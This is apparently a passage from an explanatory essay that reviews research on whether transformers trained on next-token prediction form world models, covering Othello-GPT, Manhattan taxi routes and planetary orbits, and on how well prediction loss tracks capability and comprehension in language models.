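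To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small separate program trained to read something, such as the colour of the disc on a certain square, from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it works. The researchers trained the probes on some games and tested them on others. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a very simple probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, can read the board. It works well when it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and less well when it classifies them as black or white.

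A probe alone is weak evidence of a world model, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call such a representation inert. Some of the information a probe detects also comes straight from the input rather than from anything the network learned. When Vafa and colleagues probed an untrained network that had processed taxi routes through Manhattan, the probe correctly identified the taxi's current intersection from 4,580 possibilities 10% of the time.

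An intervention can show whether the network uses the information. In the middle of a game, researchers change the activations to represent a different board, for example one where a black disc has become white, and let the network continue. If the network didn't use this representation, its predictions would stay the same. In Othello-GPT, the predictions changed to fit the edited board, which is good evidence that the network works out its moves from an internal record of the discs.

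The two-part test supports this conclusion for one version of the model but not for another. Li and colleagues trained one version on artificial games made of legal moves and another on championship games. The two looked similar on the usual measures, legal moves and probes. But Vafa and colleagues found that the version trained on artificial games did well on both parts of their test, while the championship version usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on the models, the version trained on artificial games still played almost perfectly, but the championship version failed at once.

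The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the training games explain the difference. Random games probably reach every kind of position, but expert games reach only a small part of what the rules allow, so a model trained on expert games can do well without learning the rest.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

In Othello the moves determine the board, but a reader of a detective novel has to keep several possibilities in mind. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai et al., 2024) tested whether networks can similarly keep track of several possibilities.

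Suppose a machine has two hidden states. In the first it prints the letter A 80% of the time, and in the second only 20% of the time. After each letter there is a 10% chance that it switches states. An observer who starts out thinking both states equally likely and then sees an A should put the chance that the machine was in the first state at 80%. Since it may have switched after printing the A, the chance that it is in the first state now is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The chance that the next letter is an A is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 64%. To keep predicting as well as possible, the observer has to update the estimated chance of being in the first state after every letter.

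When a process has three hidden states, we can plot the observer's probabilities as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. For one process that Shai and colleagues used, the points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers calculated this fractal from the known rules of the process, then trained a transformer on the process's output alone. When they projected the network's activations onto a suitable plane, the points closely resembled the predicted fractal.

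A pattern this specific is unlikely to arise by accident. It suggests that a network trained only to predict tokens can represent how likely each hidden state is, as Sutskever's argument about the detective novel requires. But this evidence comes from reading activations, so it doesn't by itself show that the network uses the fractal to make its predictions. The researchers also chose a very simple process with three hidden states, far fewer than a novel has.

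### An impossible map of Manhattan

The best-known negative result comes from Vafa and colleagues, who trained transformers to predict the next turn in taxi trips through Manhattan. They wrote each trip as a sequence of its starting point, destination and turns. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks through the streets. The first had 89 million parameters and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

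All three models predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The first also found the shortest path on 97% of new trips. A probe identified the taxi's current intersection from the activations in at least 91% of cases. The two-part test gave very different results. So did a test with detours, in which the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

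| Training routes | Legal next turns | Pairs of routes to one corner treated alike | Differences between corners recognised | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% of turns forced | Valid trips, 75% of turns forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Altered distances | about 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 51% |

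The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's routes, using a program that added false streets only when a route required them. Even the map from the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

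### Does the model lack a map or lose its place?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disputed this conclusion after examining the internals of a random-walk model. They found representations of each intersection and of the streets between them. A probe of the model's activations correctly predicted where a given turn would take the taxi for 89% of the legal moves tested.

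They then tested whether the model used this map. They chose two corners that were each one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one corner, they edited the activations to represent the other. In 93% of 200 cases, the model predicted the move that was right for the other corner. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they inserted the representation of a random corner. So the map passes the same kind of test as Othello-GPT's board.

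According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes errors because it loses track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections with a limited number of activations, so the representations overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the representation of another intersection can become stronger, and the model may predict a turn that is legal only there. This happens mainly on trips unlike those in training. The training trips usually began 9 moves from their destination, while the trips used to draw the map began a median of 32 moves away.

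The researchers also looked at 146 pairs of routes that led to the same corner. The model failed the compression test on 94 pairs, but its activations represented the right corner after both routes in every pair. The errors came later, in continuations that took the taxi on long, unusual journeys. Strengthening the position signal after each move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours from 63% to 72%. This supports the diagnosis, though many failures remained.

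The design of the network matters too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argued that some of the original test trips required longer planning than the training had covered, so they used closer destinations. They also found that adding layers helped greatly, while widening them hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues tested a narrower random-walk model with 48 layers, which completed 78% of trips with detours, compared with 63% for the much larger original.

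But this defence doesn't apply to the models trained on sensible routes. A probe could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in those models, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. They also completed almost no trips when detours were frequent. As Vafa and colleagues had said, these models had a very poor map even though nearly all their turns were legal.

The dispute over the random-walk model is partly about what the two-part test measures. A driver with a perfect map who often misreads street signs would also fail it. The test would show that this driver is unreliable but wouldn't identify the cause.

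### Planets without gravity

Another experiment tested whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new problem. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model's predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

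In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that applies to many other problems:

F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

The gravitational force F between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses, m₁ and m₂, divided by the square of the distance r between them. To see whether the transformer had made the same advance, the researchers trained it further to predict forces from the planets' movements. Then they searched for the formula that best fit its predictions.

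The formulas were nonsense, and each of five samples of solar systems produced a different one. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses and distances recovered Newton's law every time from the same number of examples.

The model did not find the law even though the researchers had supplied two correct forces from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to infer. Without those forces, no model could work out the force on a light planet from its orbit, because the orbit hardly depends on the planet's mass. The researchers also tried systems with two bodies of similar mass, and the model still did not find the law.

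Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the way the experiment turned positions into tokens. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The tokens didn't encode that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501, so the network had to learn the layout of space from the data. They found that it had learned only a rough layout, at least in a form that a simple probe can read. Without accurate distances, it could hardly calculate gravity.

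They therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, and the result depended on how many earlier positions the model was given. With only the last two, a probe could recover the gravitational force from the activations almost perfectly (an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100, it recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998), so what the model had learned was closer to Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses than to Newton's explanation of them by force.

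The Kepler-like model also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to errors. The experiment weakens the claim that transformers can't learn Newtonian mechanics, but it doesn't support the claim that good prediction produces it. The researchers got a model to represent Newton's forces by hiding information that improves predictions. They also relied on probes, so they didn't establish that either model calculates its predictions from the quantities they found.

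### Learning only as much as the next move needs

Vafa and colleagues also examined Othello models that produced a legal move at least 99% of the time. They trained the models further to write out the whole board. Even when the board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models seemed to have kept the distinctions that affect the next move, but not all of the others.

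Researchers reported in 2024 that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb instead of one coherent procedure. This is compatible with the earlier intervention results, because a network could use rules of thumb to work out the state of the board and then choose its moves from that. Its representation of the board would then be unreliable in positions where those rules are unreliable.

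Some of the study's results are more favourable. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves could learn to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy. The same network without that earlier training reached only 75%. Predicting moves had evidently taught it a good deal about the board, including things the list of legal moves doesn't directly reveal.

### High accuracy without a plan

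Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped puzzle shows how a good average can hide one crucial failure. Their models learned the correct path for all 200,000 training puzzles, but on new puzzles of the same shape they chose the right path no more often than chance. This was true even of GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text.

To check that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers gave them a random first step. The models nearly always followed that path to its end, even when it led away from the goal. Suppose there are five paths, each with 20 points after the centre. The shortcut alone then gives a top-1 accuracy of 96% when the model sees the correct path so far, but a model continuing from its own predictions reaches the goal only 20% of the time.

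The networks could solve the puzzle. When Bachmann and Nagarajan asked for the path in reverse, starting from the goal, even models trained from scratch learned to solve it, because each step then required only a simple search. They conjectured that next-token training would fail in the same way on harder tasks, such as planning a story.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that standard training fails on the original puzzle, even with only nine points. But small changes made the puzzle learnable while the model still predicted one token at a time. One change hid or replaced some earlier tokens during training, so the model could not always rely on the shortcut and had to practise parts of the longer search. Frydenlund concluded that the puzzle's unusual design causes much of the failure, and that the broader claim about next-token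 prediction is unfounded or at least very limited. The solutions worked less well on larger puzzles, so they don't show that standard training can teach planning in general.

### Tests of large language models

Large language models can write an explicit world model when asked. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (November 2026), five models turned descriptions of games into world models that a computer could run. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed a validity check, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the reference version. The most common error was adding structure. Not every mismatch was a mistake. When all five models departed from the reference on the same game, the description probably allowed several reasonable versions.

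In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether models can keep track of a world without writing a program. They gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, rules for changing it and a list of events, and asked for the final grid. The models could reason at length but had no tools. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, got every cell right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64.

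That decline could come from a low error rate rather than a poor world model. A system that applied the rules correctly to 97% of events and never recovered from a mistake would get about 14% of the grids right after 64 events (0.97^64). Like the taxi that loses its place, it could have learned the rules well and still be unreliable over a long sequence. The score also counts a grid with one wrong cell as a complete failure. After eight events, two of the weaker models had similar scores, but on grids that both got wrong, one typically had 14 wrong cells and the other 67.

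*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a less tidy task, in which they had to keep a simulated world consistent as a story unfolded and earlier events limited what could happen later. Scores fell as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world. Every model was worst at checking which events had caused which.

Large models can also represent a structure without using it. Lepori and colleagues studied models that were given a random walk through an invented network of places, each labelled with an arbitrary word. The models could represent the layout but struggled to use that representation in later tasks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that showing models a few worked examples led them to use such representations.

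Older models sometimes failed the two-part test even when they solved the problem completely. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats. When the clues determined who sat where, GPT-4 always answered correctly. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated the two sets alike only 21% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues found similar results in a small 2025 test with orbits. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other 440 values. Most of their answers were poor. Their training data surely covered Newton's law, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. The models may have failed to recognise the problem even if they had learned the law.

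### How far do small models speak for large ones?

The small models show that a network can predict almost perfectly with a faulty world model, so high accuracy alone never proves that it has a good one. Othello-GPT refutes the claim that a system trained only on sequences can't represent what lies behind them. These conclusions don't depend on the size of the network, because one clear example is enough for each.

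The experiments provide much less evidence about how often large models have good world models. A taxi model's only information about Manhattan comes from the turns it was trained on. A large language model has been trained on descriptions of streets, travel guides and discussions of navigation, and its developers have trained it further on problems with checkable answers. It may have learned some subjects thoroughly and others only as well as it needed to predict common texts.

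The range of the training data mattered in every taxi and Othello experiment that varied it. Models learned more about the underlying world from random walks and artificial games than from sensible routes and expert play. Ordinary writing is more like the sensible routes, since people mention what is interesting and leave out what everyone knows. But people also write about the same things for many purposes, and their mistakes, arguments and fiction cover situations that a careful textbook would omit. For most subjects, nobody knows which effect is stronger.

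The two-part test is also hard to apply to ordinary language. We can list every legal continuation of an Othello game, but no such list exists for a conversation. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) points out that open-ended tasks have no single correct answer, so it checks whether a model's responses are consistent with each other. Even two stories that leave the characters in the same situation could reasonably continue in different styles.

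The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of having a world model. A model has one in the weak sense if a probe can read the state of the world from its activations. In the strong sense, the model must also use this representation, which must be coherent and work in new situations. The survey concludes that the evidence for large language models mostly supports the weak sense, and that a model can reach the strong sense where its training data cover a subject densely enough.

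However, a large model doesn't have to keep the whole state of the world in its activations. As the survey points out, an agent can keep a map or notes, or write a program that simulates its surroundings, and consult them when needed. The world model then belongs to the whole system, and people can inspect it. A model that wrote a correct simulator for the grids of Xu and colleagues could get 64 events right as reliably as it gets one right. Its answers would depend on whether it had understood the rules well enough to write the program.

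## Does a better predictor understand more?

A network can predict almost perfectly with a faulty world model, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that a particular model understands its subject. Loss might still be a good guide on average, but it is a very poor one for comparing people with models. Among models, better predictors usually do better on tests of ability, though later training can raise test scores a great deal without improving the reported loss.

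### People and GPT-2

The clearest counterexample comes from GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) and tested it on CoQA, a collection of conversations in which one person asks another a series of questions about a passage. They gave GPT-2 the passage and the conversation so far, and treated its continuation as its answer.

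CoQA answers get an F1 score, which measures how well their words overlap with the answers people gave. If the expected answer is "her older brother" and a model writes "her brother", both words are right but one expected word is missing, so the F1 score is 80 out of 100. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 55. People score about 89, short of 100 partly because two people can word the same answer differently.

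Shlegeris and colleagues report in their revised paper that a version of GPT-2 half that size consistently beats people at next-token prediction. Yet GPT-2 was far worse than people at answering questions, when it should have been better if comprehension simply rose as loss fell.

The format may explain part of the gap, because GPT-2 was a base model that had not been trained to answer questions. But the earlier questions and answers gave it examples to follow, and Radford and colleagues noticed that it often used simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. A system that does this has recognised what kind of answer is wanted without working out which one is right.

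Training on example questions also mattered. A system based on BERT, a network that learns by filling in missing words, was already close to the human score on CoQA after training on that test's examples.

### Better predictors among models

Loss is a better guide to ability when models are compared with each other. On internal OpenAI code that the models had not seen, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

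Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these losses use natural logarithms. The perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1, and the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%. This modest improvement in predicting code accompanied a very large improvement in what the models could do. Raschka stresses that the loss doesn't measure success at tasks, but he finds it fascinating how well it tracks people's impressions of real-world performance.

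Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

A language model's loss on a company's code can track its ability to prove theorems, even though most of the loss comes from trivial choices and deduction may contribute almost nothing to it. This is because larger networks, more data and better training methods make models better at surnames, page layouts, grammar and deduction all at once. Similarly, shoe size is a fair guide to reading ability among schoolchildren, because both increase with age, but nobody would use it to compare a ten-year-old with a small-footed adult. People acquired their comprehension in a different way from models, so their loss doesn't indicate how much they have.

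Such a correlation also doesn't show which abilities come with which loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted where the various abilities would fall on OpenAI's chart. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But forecasting general strength is different from knowing in advance that a loss of 0.76 would be enough for new mathematics.

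### More ability at the same loss

Anthropic replied to OpenAI's figures with its own, which included scores on an internal index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the losses and index scores of four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
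| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, presumably because both began as the same base model or very similar ones, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the gap opened after pretraining. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, predicts text better than o1 or o3 but scores lower than both.

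The same is true of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Their losses can't be compared with those in the table because each company measures loss on its own code.

The table also gives some support for using loss as a measure of capability. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both ordinary chat models, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. The better predictor is probably the more capable model when both have had similar later training, but loss may rank them in the wrong order when that training differs.

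Some of o1's advantage over GPT-4o comes from being better at working things out, rather than from understanding more. Someone who has to multiply 38 by 47 instantly will probably get it wrong but will get it right with a pencil, even though they understand the question equally well both times. With a complicated text, however, working things out is often part of understanding it. A reader who stops to establish who could have entered the locked room understands a detective novel better than one who reads straight on. So o1's training should have improved its comprehension of harder texts, but not of sentences that need no working out.

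OpenAI also reported that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so loss does not reflect the skill that most distinguishes o1 from GPT-4o. This fits the earlier arithmetic about the culprit's name, since few tokens in ordinary text or code depend on a long deduction. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

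### Was the loss really flat?

Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. If so, the models became much more useful over that time while barely improving as predictors.

Some of that flatness could be an artefact of GPT-4o's new tokenizer, which has about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the test code, a loss of 0.904 on the new tokens would be equivalent to 0.904 × 0.95, or 0.86, on the old ones, clearly better than GPT-4's 0.91.

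The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits it has little unseen code to test on. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 is safer than comparing models across three years, because a flaw in the test should affect two models with the same base in the same way.

### Separating loss from everything else

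Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), tried to measure how much ability changes when loss doesn't. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Anyone can download these models' weights, so Ivanov could compute their losses on the same texts, which nobody outside the companies can do for GPT-4o or Claude. The losses are those of the base models, adjusted for tokenizer differences. Ivanov measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

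Ivanov then found the values of a, b and c for which this formula came closest to the models' scores:

index ≈ a + b × loss + c × release date

The formula uses loss and release date together to account for 90% of the variation in the scores, so the 90% can't be attributed to loss alone. When two models have base models with the same loss but were released a year apart, the newer one scores on average 6.9 points higher on the index (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0).

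The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was about 52% as fast as progress overall (35% to 75%). Release date stands in for everything besides predicting text that developers got better at over those 18 months, and post-training is the most likely candidate. All 19 models were already reasoning models, so the gain can't come from the initial switch to reasoning training, which separates o1 from GPT-4o.

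Ivanov got much the same result whether he measured loss on web pages, on code or on a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. This partly answers another of Ord's criticisms, that loss on code makes recent models look better than they are because developers now train them on more code. The estimate changed more when Ivanov restricted the analysis to a single company's models, though 52% stayed within the margin of error. Nineteen models from a year and a half are a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the trend also holds for the closed models of the leading companies.

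### Raising the loss without losing ability

Both companies published their figures because of Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits to how far loss may fall, and wait at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Objections to the proposal show what loss doesn't measure. One is that a company could stop at the agreed loss and keep improving its models with reinforcement learning, which Kaplan's figures show can add a lot of ability. Ivanov's estimate implies that a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

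Another objection is that companies could change the loss itself. Anthropic says they could do so through their choice of training data and test format. Ivanov gives a more extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite if the test contains a Z, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

A less drastic trick would work nearly as well. Suppose a developer halves every probability a model gives and spreads the other half evenly over the whole vocabulary. The right token then gets about half its former probability, which raises the loss by at most 1 bit (0.69 nats). A model with OpenAI's loss of 0.76 would end up at about 1.45, much worse than GPT-3.5. But it would still rank the tokens in the same order, so if it always chose the top-ranked token, its answers would be identical. The human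 volunteers' poor calibration probably raised their estimated loss in a similar way.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Researchers can give a model two versions of a text that differ only in the few words that require inference, so that an average over all the words doesn't hide them. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* with BrainBench, 200 pairs of abstracts from 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* articles. One abstract in each pair was the original, and the other was a version in which neuroscientists had changed the results but kept the text coherent.

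The researchers calculated each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice, so the models did not have to answer a question. Suppose the methods describe a drug given to rats, and where the abstract reports the effect on memory, a model gives a probability of 0.2 to "improved", the word in the original, and 0.05 to "impaired", the word in the altered version. The original then has an advantage of 2 bits. If the rest of the text is equally likely in both versions, this changes the average loss over a 250-token abstract by only 0.008 bits per token, but it is enough to decide the choice.

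The models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff. Guessing would give 50%. Each of the 15 models beat the human average. Experts who rated themselves in the top fifth for knowledge of an item reached 66.2%.

Much of the models' success depended on relating the results to the rest of the abstract, as a reader who understands an abstract has to do, and not just on noticing odd wording. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the altered results. They also did worse when the researchers swapped in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, which kept the general topic but removed the details of the study.

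Memorisation is another possible explanation. Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how much zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. If a model predicts a text very easily but zlib can't compress it much, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, articles known to be in some models' training data looked much the same on this test as articles known not to be, so it may miss texts that a model saw only once or twice. The models also did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones, which is more reassuring because the earlier articles were more likely to appear in the training data in some form.

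The models' higher accuracy is good evidence that they can relate methods to results, but weak evidence that they understand neuroscience papers better than neuroscientists do. An expert who picks the wrong abstract has usually understood both versions and simply expected a different result. The models were trained on far more of the literature than any expert could read, and in a noisy field, exposure to the results of thousands of similar experiments makes prediction easier. The models and the experts also had difficulty with different items. Across the 200 items, the correlation between a model's performance and the experts' averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Part of that difference is probably due to noise in the human answers.

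Being a better predictor in general helped only up to a point. Models with 7 billion parameters did better than the smallest models tested and about as well as much larger ones. Training one of the 7-billion-parameter models further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles improved its score, so knowledge of the field seems to have mattered more than size.

Chat models did worse than their base models. Luo and colleagues suspect that training for conversation hinders scientific inference. A simpler explanation is that post-training alters a model's probabilities, which are all that BrainBench scores. A chat model could therefore fail even if it would have picked the right abstract when asked directly. The reverse happened with o1, where post-training raised scores on direct tests but left the reported loss unchanged.

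### Reading the abstract backwards

A follow-up study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), trained models on scientific text in reverse order, which is not how any person learns to read, and found that they also excelled at BrainBench. The study concludes that language models are general pattern learners that can process text whether or not it has the structure of human language.

Probability theory makes this result less surprising, and less of a challenge to the idea that the models understood the abstracts, than it first seems. The probability of a whole text is the same whether it is calculated from the beginning or from the end. Suppose that out of 100 abstracts, 20 are about a sedative, 30 report longer sleep, and 18 do both. Reading forwards, "sedative" has a probability of 0.2, and "longer sleep" after it has a probability of 18/20, or 0.9. Reading backwards, "longer sleep" has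 a probability of 0.3, and "sedative" after it has a probability of 18/30, or 0.6. The product is 0.18 in both directions. A perfect backward predictor would therefore give every abstract the same perplexity as a perfect forward one, and would make the same choices on BrainBench.

Real networks can learn the link between methods and results from either direction, which was not guaranteed because they are imperfect. This is strong evidence against the claim that these models process abstracts as people do. It is much weaker evidence about comprehension, because a detective who hears the clues in the wrong order can still work out who committed the crime.

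### Simple questions, asked again and again

For current models, direct questions are a better test of understanding than any prediction score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each of the 136 original questions has three variants that change a name, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture but require the same reasoning. Every original was one that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

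The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also used a stricter score, the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this score the best five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. The weakest models did far worse, and one scored below 20%.

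The drop is smaller than it looks. If a model had a 97% chance of success on each independent try, it would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The top models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of families. A model would get roughly these scores if, for example, it never failed on 86% of the families and got about a fifth of its answers wrong in the rest. Such a model is reliable on most simple tasks and unreliable on a few, rather than slightly unreliable on all of them.

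The best models could solve every family at least once in 16 tries, so they had each of the tested abilities to some degree. But when a model succeeds with one version of a question and fails after the names are changed, its method must depend on something irrelevant to the answer. That is a more serious sign of poor understanding than an occasional failure on the same wording, which is harder to interpret and also happens to people.

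The volunteers, who could use only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, got 90.8% of the original questions right. Kelly and colleagues attributed all of the volunteers' mistakes to human error rather than unclear questions. The best models were therefore more accurate on a single try than a typical volunteer, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four volunteers could answer. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models also answered variants of the questions and the volunteers didn't. No volunteer answered the same question several times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

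Errors in visual perception, which have little to do with language, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That includes the 31% of all wrong answers that came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and the 23% that came from miscounting objects (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model that counts five mugs when there are four has usually understood the question but misperceived the picture. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

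Of the 544 questions, 228 were text questions. The 18 models together got about 9.4% of answers wrong. If the 27% of errors that were not visual all came from text questions, the models got about 6% of text questions wrong, compared with about 12% of questions with images. These rates include the weaker models, so the best five must do considerably better on text.

Even the text errors are an imperfect guide to comprehension. At least 120 of the 228 text questions involve arithmetic, applying rules to symbols, obeying restrictions on the answer or rearranging strings of characters. A model has to understand the instruction to do these tasks, but the hard part is carrying it out exactly. A model that processes text as tokens also doesn't receive the individual letters it has to rearrange. Only 12 questions test whether a model grasps implied meaning, such as obvious sarcasm, and another 8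 require a chain of logical deductions.
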